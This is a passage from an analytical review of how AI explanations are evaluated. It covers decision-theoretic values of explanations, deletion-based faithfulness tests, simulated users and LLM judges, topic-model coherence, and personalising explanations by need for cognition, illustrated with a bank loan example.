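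People who couldn't tell what the features meant agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% in the regular group. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on a model when they have no intuitions to judge it by.

However, the comparison depends heavily on which predictions the study used. Each participant saw eight profiles, either young people with master's degrees or people in their late forties with only a middle-school education. For half of them, the model's prediction contradicted the common belief that education matters more than age, such as a low income for a graduate. The 70 people in the regular group who held the expected beliefs agreed with those predictions less than a quarter of the time on average, but with the plausible ones about 87% of the time. So intuitions did not simply make people more sceptical. If the model had made mostly plausible predictions,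 the regular group might well have agreed more often than the group with hidden features.

Another comparison isolates the effect of the explanation better, because the predictions were identical. When the model predicted a high income for a young graduate, or a low income for an older person with little schooling, and gave education as the reason, those 70 people agreed 90.71% of the time. When it gave age as the reason, they agreed 83.57% of the time. The difference of about 7 points is modest, given how implausible it is to explain someone's high income by their youth, and it suggests that most people judged the answer more than the reason.

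The study measured agreement, not whether people were right, so it can't show that intuitions help people catch errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly test their theorems.

### What is an explanation worth to a decision?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They first describe the task by its possible actions a, such as lending or refusing, and its possible states s, such as whether the applicant would repay. Each combination of a and s has a payoff, which measures how good the action is in that state, and a prior gives the probability of each state before anyone has looked at the case.

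They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each state occurs with each piece of information and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is this reasoner's average payoff after seeing information V. R(∅) is the average payoff with only the prior. X stands for the features of the case and D for the decisions that people make without the explanation. B is the average payoff that real people achieve. With these, Guo and colleagues define three values:

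theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

human-complementary value = R(X) − R(D)

behavioural value = B with the explanation − B without it

Suppose that 60% of the bank's applicants would repay, and that each correct decision is worth one point. Someone who knew only that percentage would lend to everybody and average 0.60. If an ideal reasoner with the full application would average 0.85, the theoretic value is 0.25. Suppose also that officers who see the score but no explanation are right 75% of the time, and that even an ideal reasoner could get no more than 0.75 from their decisions. The human-complementary value is then 0.10, the value in the application that the officers fail to use. Finally, suppose the bank gives an explanation to a randomly chosen half of its officers, and they average 0.77. The behavioural value is 0.02, a fifth of the 0.10 available.

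This is more informative than the experimental result alone. A gain of 0.02 would be disappointing if the maximum possible gain were 0.10, but excellent if it were 0.03. The bank can also calculate the first two values before testing any explanation on people, and drop the idea if there is little to gain.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The theoretic value doesn't mention the explanation at all, which seems strange in a formula for the value of explanations. Guo and colleagues have a reason for this. A program produces the explanation from the features and the prediction. An ideal reasoner who has both could therefore work out the explanation without being given it. Having it can't hurt, since the reasoner could ignore it, and it can't help, since it contains nothing new. So the reasoner's payoff is the same either way:

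R(features, prediction and explanation) = R(features and prediction)

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the true state, the signal they started with is at least as valuable for every decision. Here each set of information can be produced from the other, so they are equally valuable. By the same argument, the prediction adds no value for a reasoner who already has all the model's inputs.

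Anyone who thinks explanations help is therefore assuming that people can't extract everything from the features by themselves. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. Some people get only a blurred version of what the features show, and an explanation may be easier to read. Others have accurate beliefs but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation may help them judge whether to trust the model. Both plausibly describe a hurried loan officer, but they are assumptions, not findings about real officers.

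The ideal reasoner is also assumed to know how often applicants like this one repay, which no real officer knows exactly. An officer can therefore learn something new about the world from an explanation that shows similar past customers and how they repaid, even though the reasoner would learn nothing from it.

R(X) is a ceiling only if X includes everything the officer knows. An officer may, for example, have learned on the phone that the applicant has a new job. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether adding people's decisions to the features in X would raise the ideal reasoner's payoff. If it would, people must know something that isn't in X, and the ceiling has to be higher than R(X).

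### The biopsy example

Guo and colleagues calculated these values for a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, and one that finds none scores 0. Not doing a biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, because nobody observes the disease without a biopsy. They chose 0.5 for the demonstration. They took their data from hospital records and chest X-rays, and used blood tests to determine which patients counted as having heart disease.

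The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal reasoner would achieve with only the prior. This suggests physicians could gain something by reading each case better. Guo and colleagues also calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from each of four explanations alone. The two that showed a similar patient were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth far less than the features.

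Guo and colleagues generated the "human" decisions by applying a set of rules to written X-ray reports, and no physicians took part. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which means that an ideal reasoner could learn hardly anything from these decisions beyond the prior. Real physicians would presumably know more, so the example demonstrates the calculation but provides little evidence of how much physicians could gain from explanations.

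X-rays also create a technical problem because no two are identical. A program that looked up each image in the data would find exactly one outcome and appear to predict it with certainty. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases together and check that the result holds for cases they set aside. The ceiling then depends on the grouping. They point out that participants in an experiment would have to see the grouped information too, since people who see the original cases may have more information than the "ideal" reasoner.

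### Random highlighting and real gains

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to real people by reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The AI was right 87% of the time. People were right 51.1% of the time without help, which is about the same as guessing. Their accuracy rose to 61.9% when they saw the AI's answer, and to 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words.

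In the reanalysis, the heatmaps had a behavioural value of 0.10, or ten percentage points of accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). Showing two similar reviews had a value of 0.08. Highlighting ten words at random, which gives no information about how the model works, still had a value of 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

These gains probably came largely from people deferring to an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Lai and Tan report that people with real heatmaps followed the AI's answer 78.7% of the time. The AI was 87% accurate, so if they had followed it equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, their accuracy would have been 0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213, or 71.2%. They scored 72.5%, so deference accounts for almost all of their accuracy. Simply telling people that the AI was 87% accurate worked at least as well as the heatmap, with a score of 74.6%. Even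 falsely telling people that it was only 50% accurate led to higher scores than showing them the answer alone. So although the behavioural value is a good measure of benefit, it is a poor measure of understanding.

The other experiment was Bansal and colleagues' study of people who judged whether reviews were positive. The reanalysis found behavioural values between −0.02 and 0.01 for the four kinds of explanation, on both beer and book reviews. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that people were already good at the task, and the explanations contained almost no further information for an ideal reasoner who knew people's decisions. They argue that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result. But they made this prediction after the result was known, and they needed the participants' own decisions to calculate it. A fairer test would be to run a small pilot without explanations,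 publish a prediction and then run the full experiment.

The ceilings are approximate in both experiments because participants read the original reviews while the ideal reasoner used grouped ones. Guo and colleagues also had to reconstruct the explanations for the hotel reviews because the dataset did not include them.

In their last demonstration, they trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and an auditor had to work out which had produced a piece of text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier for people to describe. The information available to an ideal reasoner rose until the explanation listed three features, then levelled off. The auditor's accuracy rose by 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five, well short of the ceiling. But the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B,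 so the result may not hold for people.

### Between the alien and the ideal reasoner

Chen and colleagues show that an explanation can't improve the decisions of someone who knows nothing about the subject and already makes the best use of the prediction. Guo and colleagues show the same for someone who can work everything out from the features. Explanations can therefore only help people between these extremes, who know enough to judge a reason but still need one. This fits Wang and Yin's finding that explanations were less effective when the subject was forest types, which was unfamiliar to people.

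The hotel review results don't contradict Chen and colleagues' theorem, which is about the best result a person could achieve. Without explanations, people did no better than guessing, so they were almost in the alien's position, and explanations raised their accuracy by ten points. But someone who copied every one of the AI's answers would have scored 87%, and no group came near that. The explanations brought people closer to a result they could have reached without them, and theorems about ideal use neither predict nor rule out that kind of gain.

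Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) link the bits to the payoffs in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They consider a person who must state the probability of each outcome, and whose penalty grows as the probability they gave to the actual outcome falls (a rule called log loss). For this task, the value of a piece of information equals its mutual information with the outcome. Jung and Nardelli's score is therefore a special case of a decision value, where the decision is to state probabilities for the model's output. That is a reasonable task for someone who wants to anticipate the model, but the loan officer can already see the model's score and needs to predict repayment.

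Amin and colleagues study advice from an AI rather than explanations, but their main result applies to both. The benefit of help equals the value it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. They focus on one kind of misuse, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when both rest on the same facts. For example, an officer who has already marked an applicant down for late payments may do so again after reading that late payments lowered the score. Jung and Nardelli's formula would give this explanation a value of zero, even though it could do harm. The behavioural value can be negative, so it would reflect that harm.

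Guo and colleagues also object to Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify the advice. They argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing anything about the right answer in a given case. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants doesn't let officers verify any particular score, but it might lead them to look harder at the accounts they already have.

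All three approaches require information about what users can do without an explanation. The bank could collect much of this in one pilot by having officers decide a few hundred past applications with the model's score but no explanation, and then estimate each applicant's risk themselves. The decisions would give Guo and colleagues' D, and the estimates would partly show the intuitions that Chen and colleagues call H. For Jung and Nardelli's u, the officers would have to estimate the model's score before seeing it. None of this would work for applicants, who make one application at a time and have no record of past decisions to learn from.

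The bank would still have to choose the payoffs. Guo and colleagues suggest handling disagreement by calculating the value at every threshold where someone might switch from one action to the other, and taking the lowest. But the lowest value over all possible thresholds will usually be close to zero, because information makes no difference to a bank that would lend to everyone or to no one. Somebody has to narrow the range, and the people involved may not agree on how. A default costs the bank money, while a mistaken refusal denies a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. An explanation that made officers refuse more borderline applicants could have a positive value with the bank's payoffs and a negative one with the applicants'.

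## Can explanation quality be scored without asking people?

The bank could vary the explanation method, the number of features and the wording to generate thousands of versions of an explanation, far more than it could test on its loan officers. A program can score them all overnight for almost nothing, and another team can rerun it to check the result.

For some purposes, a program may also score explanations better than a person can. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works, because anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. They judge whether it is plausible instead. If an image classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a heatmap that highlights the snow is faithful, but people may give it a low score because it leaves out the animal.

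Understanding is a fact about people, so an automatic score can only be a proxy for testing them. Researchers have to show that the score reliably predicts how well people understand the explanation.

### What researchers check

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only examples that looked convincing, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all papers, recruited experts in the subject.

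The review divides explanation quality into twelve properties and lists ways to score each of them without a user study.

| Property | What it means | Example of an automatic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | Change in output when a program removes the important features |
| Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour | How often a simple stand-in gives the same output as the model |
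| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Similarity of explanations for two models with the same outputs |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Similarity of explanations after a tiny change in the input |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes one outcome from another | Difference between the explanations for two outcomes |
| Covariate complexity | Its features make sense to people | Match between features and concepts that people have labelled |
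| Compactness | It is short | Number of features or rules |
| Composition | Its format and organisation are clear | Resemblance of generated text or images to real ones |
| Confidence | It includes accurate information about certainty | Match between stated certainty and actual results |
| Context | It suits the user's needs | Cost to the user of the changes it suggests |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people know or believe | Overlap with an answer that people marked in advance |
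| Controllability | The user can correct or steer it | Improvement after feedback from a user |

Most of the papers that measured any of these properties measured only one or two. When they measured just one, it was often coherence, which shows whether an explanation matches people's expectations but not whether it accurately describes the model.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower share of papers with human tests, the 0.7% from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory search. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", read the 253 papers they found, and counted 128 that had tested explanations on people. (The laboratory's summary gives 126.) They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

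But Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about thirty times as high. That must be partly because they looked only at new methods presented at leading conferences. Suh and colleagues' search terms probably explain some of the rest of the gap. They combined "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" and "interview", but not with "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentions a "user study". The 0.7% is therefore probably too low, although by either count most papers never tested their explanations on people. Some of the tests Suh and colleagues found were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many tested little more than whether participants found the result explainable.

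### A deletion test, step by step

The most common way to score faithfulness is to remove the features that an explanation lists as important and see how much the model's output changes. Suppose the average applicant at the bank has a credit score of 50 and the refused applicant has a score of 31. An explanation breaks the 19-point difference into the effects of late payments (−12), open loans (−8), a short time in the current job (−3) and income (+4).

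The program first ranks the features by how much they counted against the applicant, according to the explanation. It replaces the number of late payments with the average applicant's and runs the credit model again. It then replaces the number of open loans, and continues until it has replaced all four features. If the explanation is faithful, the credit score should rise quickly at first. The table compares this explanation with another that ranks time in job first, then open loans, late payments and income.

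| Features replaced | Credit score, first explanation's order | Credit score, rival's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 | 43 | 34 |
| 2 | 51 | 42 |
| 3 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 |
| Average rise over the four steps | 18.5 | 14.0 |

The first explanation does better. Replacing the features in random order would give an average rise of about 11.9, so both explanations contain some information about the model. The example assumes that each feature changes the credit score by the same amount whatever the order, which may not be true of a real model.

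This version of the test uses only the ranking, so the explanation would do equally well if it gave −50 for late payments instead of −12. To check the sizes too, the program can replace one feature at a time and compare each change in the credit score with the explanation's number for that feature.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted values. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. They also proved that this can happen with a simple weighted sum.

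Suppose feature A has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and feature B has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting A to zero changes the output by 3 and setting B to zero changes it by 5, so the best explanation puts B first. If the program instead adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output changes by 1.5 on average for A and 0.5 for B, so the best explanation puts A first. Both rankings are accurate, because B contributed more to this output but the output is more sensitive to changes in A.

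Replacing values can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old who has been in the same job for nine years. The training data included no one like this, so the model's output may change because the case is strange, not because the feature was important. To avoid this, some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features, but Nauta and colleagues point out that they are then testing a different model from the one they set out to explain. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) keeps the model and regenerates the input instead. At the bank, this would mean filling in a job history that is plausible for a 20-year-old.

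### Two faithful answers to one refusal

Faithfulness scores can disagree even when everyone uses the same replacement values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three well-known scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of them are sufficiency, which measures how little the output changes when the program keeps only the features in the explanation, and comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output changes when the program deletes those features.

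Suppose a credit model starts every applicant at 61. It subtracts 20 points if the applicant has late payments, heavy debts or both, and 10 points for a short time in their job. An applicant with all three problems scores 31. One explanation gives late payments as the reason for the score, and another gives the short time in the job.

If the program keeps only the late payments, the credit score is 41, and if it keeps only the short time in the job, the score is 51. The late payments come closer to reproducing the original score of 31, so they rank higher on sufficiency. But deleting the late payments changes nothing, because the debts still lower the score by 20 points, while deleting the short time in the job raises the score to 41. The short time in the job therefore ranks higher on comprehensiveness.

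The deletion result should matter more to an applicant who wants to know what to change, because a clean payment record alone would leave the credit score at 31. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to justify such choices by what the explanation claims and where people will use it. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send refused applicants, which give the principal reasons for the refusal. The law requires those reasons to be accurate, but it determines only some of the choices in one bank's proposed method for selecting them.

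Researchers can check a faithfulness score by trying it on a model they understand. The bank could build a credit model with known weights, explain it as if it were opaque, and see whether the faithfulness score is highest for the explanation that recovers those weights. Researchers can also scramble the model's internal parameters, a check that Nauta and colleagues trace to Adebayo and colleagues. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Some heatmaps look much like a simple outline of the objects in the image, which a program could draw without using the classifier.

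### Stability and size

To measure stability, the program makes a tiny change to the application, such as adding £10 to the income, and checks that the credit score has hardly changed. It then generates a new explanation and compares it with the original. If the three most important features were originally late payments, open loans and income, and time in job replaces income in the new explanation, two of the three still match and the overlap is 67%. The program repeats this for many applicants and many small changes, then averages the results.

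Low stability is a problem for the bank because two nearly identical applicants could get different advice. High stability is weak evidence of a good explanation, since one that blamed late payments for every refusal would be perfectly stable but wrong for applicants who always paid on time. The check on the credit score also matters, because a faithful explanation should change if £10 takes an applicant across a threshold in the model.

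Size is the easiest property to compute. A program counts the features, rules or steps through a decision tree, and a lower count stands for a simpler explanation. But "late payments" and "ratio of revolving balance to credit limit" each count as one feature, though the second is harder to understand, and an empty explanation would get the best score. Researchers therefore need to report size together with faithfulness or completeness, which usually decrease as an explanation gets shorter. Ahn and colleagues also found that shorter explanations are not always easier for users.

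The few studies that compare automatic scores with people's performance suggest that the scores alone are not a good way to choose explanations. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen (2021) had people classify images with help from an AI and its heatmaps. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how accurate the people and the AI were together, much as Colin and colleagues found for prediction tests. Baer and colleagues' experiment shows that faithfulness can still matter, but a deletion test does not measure how easily people can read a heatmap.

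### Programs that stand in for users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replaced the participants in a user study with a machine-learning program. They trained it on many examples of what a participant would see, such as a loan application and its explanation, each paired with the right answer to the study's question. They then tested it on new cases. If the program is more accurate with one kind of explanation than with another, the first kind contains more usable information for that task.

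The researchers compared this simulated user with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if a certain feature increased, and spotting a fault in the training data, where missing ages had been replaced with the average. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 people and gave each of four groups of 20 different information.

| Task | Information | Simulated user correct | People correct |
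| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What-if question | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| What-if question | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| What-if question | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Data fault | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Data fault | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated user identified the better explanation for each task, LIME for one and SHAP for the other. A single faithfulness score for each method could not have done that, because it would rank the methods the same way for both tasks. But the simulated user was far more accurate than people, and the smaller differences in its results did not appear in theirs. SHAP slightly improved the simulated user's answers to the what-if question, while people with SHAP did no better than people without an explanation.

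The gap for LIME arises because the program learned a rule from a handful of examples and only some of the people did. A positive LIME weight usually means that the output rises with the feature, so anyone who notices this can answer the what-if question from the weight's sign.

The results on the output-prediction task are less convincing. The simulated user reached 100% accuracy with LIME, compared with 81.9% for the people in Hase and Bansal's earlier study. But the simulated user received an explanation of each case it had to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal removed the explanations before testing people. Some of its accuracy may therefore have come from explanations that revealed the answers.

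Chen and colleagues recommend using simulated users to screen explanations before a user study, not to replace the study. That seems right, because a simulated user's failure is more informative than its success. If a program trained on a thousand examples can't extract the answer from an explanation, a loan officer probably can't either, unless the officer knows something the program doesn't. But the officer may still fail where the program succeeds, because the program receives the explanation as a row of numbers and would do just as well if the feature names were in a language the officer couldn't read.

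### Scoring descriptions of a network's features

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have even more explanations to evaluate. A language model contains huge numbers of internal features, each more or less active as the model reads a text, and nobody could test a description of every one on people. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues therefore automated both writing the descriptions and scoring them in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023).

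"Language models can explain neurons in language models" (OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to test those descriptions. GPT-4 received some passages, along with how active a neuron had been at each word, and wrote a short description, such as "words about owing money". It then received only the description and some new passages, and estimated the neuron's activity at each word. The description's score was based on the correlation between these estimates and the real activity. If the neuron is active at "debt" and "owes" but not at "weather", and the estimates follow the same pattern, the score is close to 1.

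Only a little over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or more. When the researchers checked the scores against people's judgments, people tended to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions. But a high score doesn't show that the neuron has any effect on what the model writes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident and found high error rates, with little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the descriptions implied. A developer who tried to correct a model by switching off its "debt" neuron might find that nothing changed.

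Predictions can also be accurate because an explanation says very little. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) scores explanations by how well an evaluator can predict a model's behaviour from them, so it separately scores how informative they are. The paper also warns that a prediction score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of an explanation's statements are true.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also rate an explanation directly, as a survey participant would. In *XAI-Arena* (September 2026), Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five common methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. The model scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps someone take the right next step). It did this as four personas, namely a developer, a data scientist,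 a manager and an end user. The instructions for each persona are only a few sentences long, and one set begins "You are an end user with no technical background".

The personas produced different ratings. GPT-5.4 rated the explanations 1.84 points lower for simplicity when playing an end user than when playing a developer. The method could therefore appeal to a bank that wants to know how applicants, officers and developers would react to an explanation without having to recruit them.

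To validate the AI ratings, the researchers asked 48 people from an online panel to rate explanations of one prediction about whether a customer would leave a phone company. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the 32 pairs of average human and AI ratings had a correlation of .693.

That figure may sound high because it combines agreement about which explanation is better with agreement about which qualities score higher. Suppose people give explanation A 6 points for clarity and 3 for actionability, and explanation B 5 and 2. The AI gives A 5 and 2, and B 6 and 3. The AI prefers the wrong explanation on both qualities, but the rank correlation across the four ratings is still 0.6 because the AI and the people both rate clarity above actionability. A bank choosing between explanations needs agreement about which one is better on a given quality. In the study, the correlations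 for individual qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, but none is reliable because each is based on only four explanations.

The correlation is also not evidence that the personas resemble the people they are named after. The researchers averaged the AI's ratings over all four personas before comparing them with the panel's, and they did not compare the developer persona with developers or the manager persona with managers. Even the end-user persona's ratings come from a model trained on a lot of text about SHAP. The model lacks the experience of someone who has been refused a loan and might know, for example, that the income on the application is out of date.

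Faithfulness is especially hard to score this way because GPT-5.4 saw the explanation and some facts about the case but couldn't run the model. Its faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test (−.127). They did rise with stability, perhaps because SHAP was both more stable than LIME and rated as more faithful. The prompt named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4 may partly have been rating SHAP's reputation.

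The scores also depend on which model is the judge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well on how understandable the explanations were overall (.673), but Claude and a smaller open model, Mistral Small 4, did not agree at all (−.015).

Even perfect agreement with the panel would only show that an AI can reproduce people's opinions. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, people's ratings did not show which explanations helped them predict a model's behavior, so an AI that copied those ratings would not have shown it either. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present XAI-Arena as a supplement to human studies. To support a stronger claim, they would have to compare its ratings with how well real users do on a test.

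### How topic-model scores drifted away from people

A well-validated proxy can also become unreliable later. This happened with topic models, programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. A topic model run on the bank's complaint letters might produce the list "loan, debt, interest, payment, arrears". Researchers used to compare these models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents.

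In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the topics. They took five words from a topic, added a sixth that didn't belong, and asked people to find it. Most people will spot "apple" among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow", but if the five words have no obvious connection, people can only guess. The models that predicted unseen text best did not generally have the most understandable topics, and sometimes had less understandable ones.

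The intruder test needs new participants for every new model, so researchers looked for an automatic score that agreed with people's judgements. They settled on coherence, which measures how often a topic's words occur near each other in a large collection such as Wikipedia. (This is a different quality from coherence in Nauta and colleagues' list.) A common version gives each pair of words a and b the value

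log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

where p(a) is the share of short stretches of text that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If "loan" and "debt" each appear in 1% of the stretches and appear together in 0.1%, the value is 1/3. If they always appear together, it is 1. The topic's coherence is the average over its pairs of words.

Coherence agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of the topic models of the time. Researchers then used it as evidence that new neural topic models were better than the old ones, without repeating the tests on people. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) ran those tests in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, comparing one older model with two neural ones on both the intruder test and people's ratings. There was a clear winner on the automatic scores, but not in people's judgements.

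A likely reason is that the new models produced different kinds of topics. For example, a list of rare chemicals may score very high because the names almost always appear together, but a reader who has never heard of them can't tell which one is the intruder. Choosing the models with the highest coherence may have made the problem worse, because it also favors models whose scores overstate how well people can understand their topics.

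### What an automatic score needs before it can replace people

The bank first has to decide what the explanation score should predict. It can measure how many wrong credit scores its officers catch when they have two minutes per application, whereas "explanation quality" is too vague to check. It should then test a range of explanations on officers and score the same explanations automatically. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted evidence from people before anyone relied on a proxy, but the bank could learn little about heatmaps or chatbots from evidence that people like short rule lists.

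The explanations used to test a score should include some of similar quality, because almost any score can separate a good explanation from nonsense. They should also include bad explanations that might score well, such as a short one that is wrong or a fluent one with no content.

Suppose the bank tests 20 designs and compares every pair. When two designs have very different automatic scores, the higher-scoring one helps officers more in 90% of the pairs. When the scores are close, it does so in only 55%, barely better than chance. A single correlation across all 20 designs would not show this difference. The bank could use the score to discard the weakest designs, but it would still have to test the rest on officers.

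The bank can't assume that the result holds for applicants, who have a different task, or for a new kind of explanation. It should also repeat the test after its developers have used the score to choose or train explanations, because they may have raised the score in ways that don't help officers. An easy precaution would be to test a few randomly chosen explanations on officers every time the bank changes its model or its explanations. If explanations with higher automatic scores no longer help officers more than those with lower scores, the bank should stop relying on the score.

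## Does fitting explanations to the individual improve them?

An automatic score gives an explanation the same mark whoever reads it, although users differ in what they need. It seems to follow that an explanation fitted to its reader should do better than one written for everybody. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, worked out what the fitting could involve. They sort the relevant facts about a user into four kinds:

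- prior knowledge, both of machine learning and of the subject
- decision information, meaning what the user would look at to make the same judgement
- preferences, such as how much time the user wants to spend
- purpose, or what the user wants the explanation for

A program can use these facts to adjust an explanation's complexity, order and presentation. For a loan officer who has two minutes and always starts with the payment record, the program might show three features instead of eight, with the payment record at the top.

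Collecting the facts needed to personalise an explanation takes the user's time and raises privacy concerns. Schneider and Handali found that personalised explanations came almost entirely from recommender systems, which already hold data about their users. A bank would often have to ask a refused applicant for more personal information to personalise its explanation of the refusal.

For two versions of an explanation to be worth having, one group must also do better with the old version and another with the new one. If the new version raises one group's test scores by 10 points and another's by 5, the bank should give it to everyone, even though the groups respond differently.

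### Need for cognition

The most common trait in this research is need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire and regard it as stable. It concerns motivation, so a clever person can still score low.

*To Explain or not to Explain* (Millecamp, Htun and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of a music recommender. One only listed songs, while the other could also show a chart comparing a song's tempo, energy and other qualities with the user's settings. The 71 people in the analysis made a playlist with each version. The researchers also measured seven personal characteristics, including musical knowledge, skill at reading charts and need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Explanations raised confidence among people with a low need for cognition and seemed to lower it among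 those with a high need.

This reversal would justify two versions of the explanation if it were in understanding. It was in confidence, and people who become less sure of a recommendation after seeing the reasons for it may have understood it better.

In a follow-up, *Knowing me, knowing you*, Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022) designed separate explanations for people low and high in each of need for cognition, musical knowledge and openness (a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas), and had people compare them. Based on people's preferences, they suggest making explanations optional for people low in need for cognition and keeping them brief for people who know little about music.

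Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, did the opposite for the same trait, pushing explanations at people low in it. Their tutoring system teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems and gives students hints, each with up to six pages of explanation. In an earlier study of the system, students low in need for cognition engaged less with the explanations, and students low in conscientiousness (self-discipline and dedication to goals) learned more when they had the explanations. Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited students low in both traits.

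Sixteen students used the original version, in which they had to press a button to see the explanation. Another 20 used an adapted version, which opened the explanation's first page along with the hint and encouraged students who closed it within 27 seconds to keep reading. Students with the adapted version looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the others. They also learned more between a test before the session and one after it. Their improvement, as a fraction of the largest improvement possible for each student, averaged 0.7, compared with 0.2 for students with the original. They also felt that they understood the hints better.

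These are striking results for a change in when a window opens, since the explanations had the same content in both versions, but they need repeating with more students. Bahel and colleagues also found that students who paid more attention to the explanations learned more (a correlation of 0.5). However, they calculated this across both groups together, and one group was higher on both measures, so the difference between the groups could explain the whole correlation. Within the original group, the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

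The experiment also included no students high in either trait, so it cannot show that the adapted version suits some students better than others. Everyone might learn more if the explanation opened by itself, although highly conscientious students in the earlier study learned more without explanations. Nobody tested the new version on such students.

A bank that knew an applicant was low in need for cognition would therefore have two conflicting recommendations. It could make the explanation optional, based on what people preferred when choosing music, or open it automatically, based on how much students learned. The right choice may depend more on the task than on need for cognition.

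### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) changed how people received an explanation instead of what it contained. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested answers and explained them. Some designs showed its suggestion immediately. Others used cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements, by making people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

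Among the 199 people in the analysis, cognitive forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 27% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately and 49% when they had no AI.

The researchers then split participants at the median score on a four-item questionnaire about need for cognition. The table covers only the questions the AI got wrong.

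| | High need for cognition: immediate | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: immediate | Low: forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI on what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

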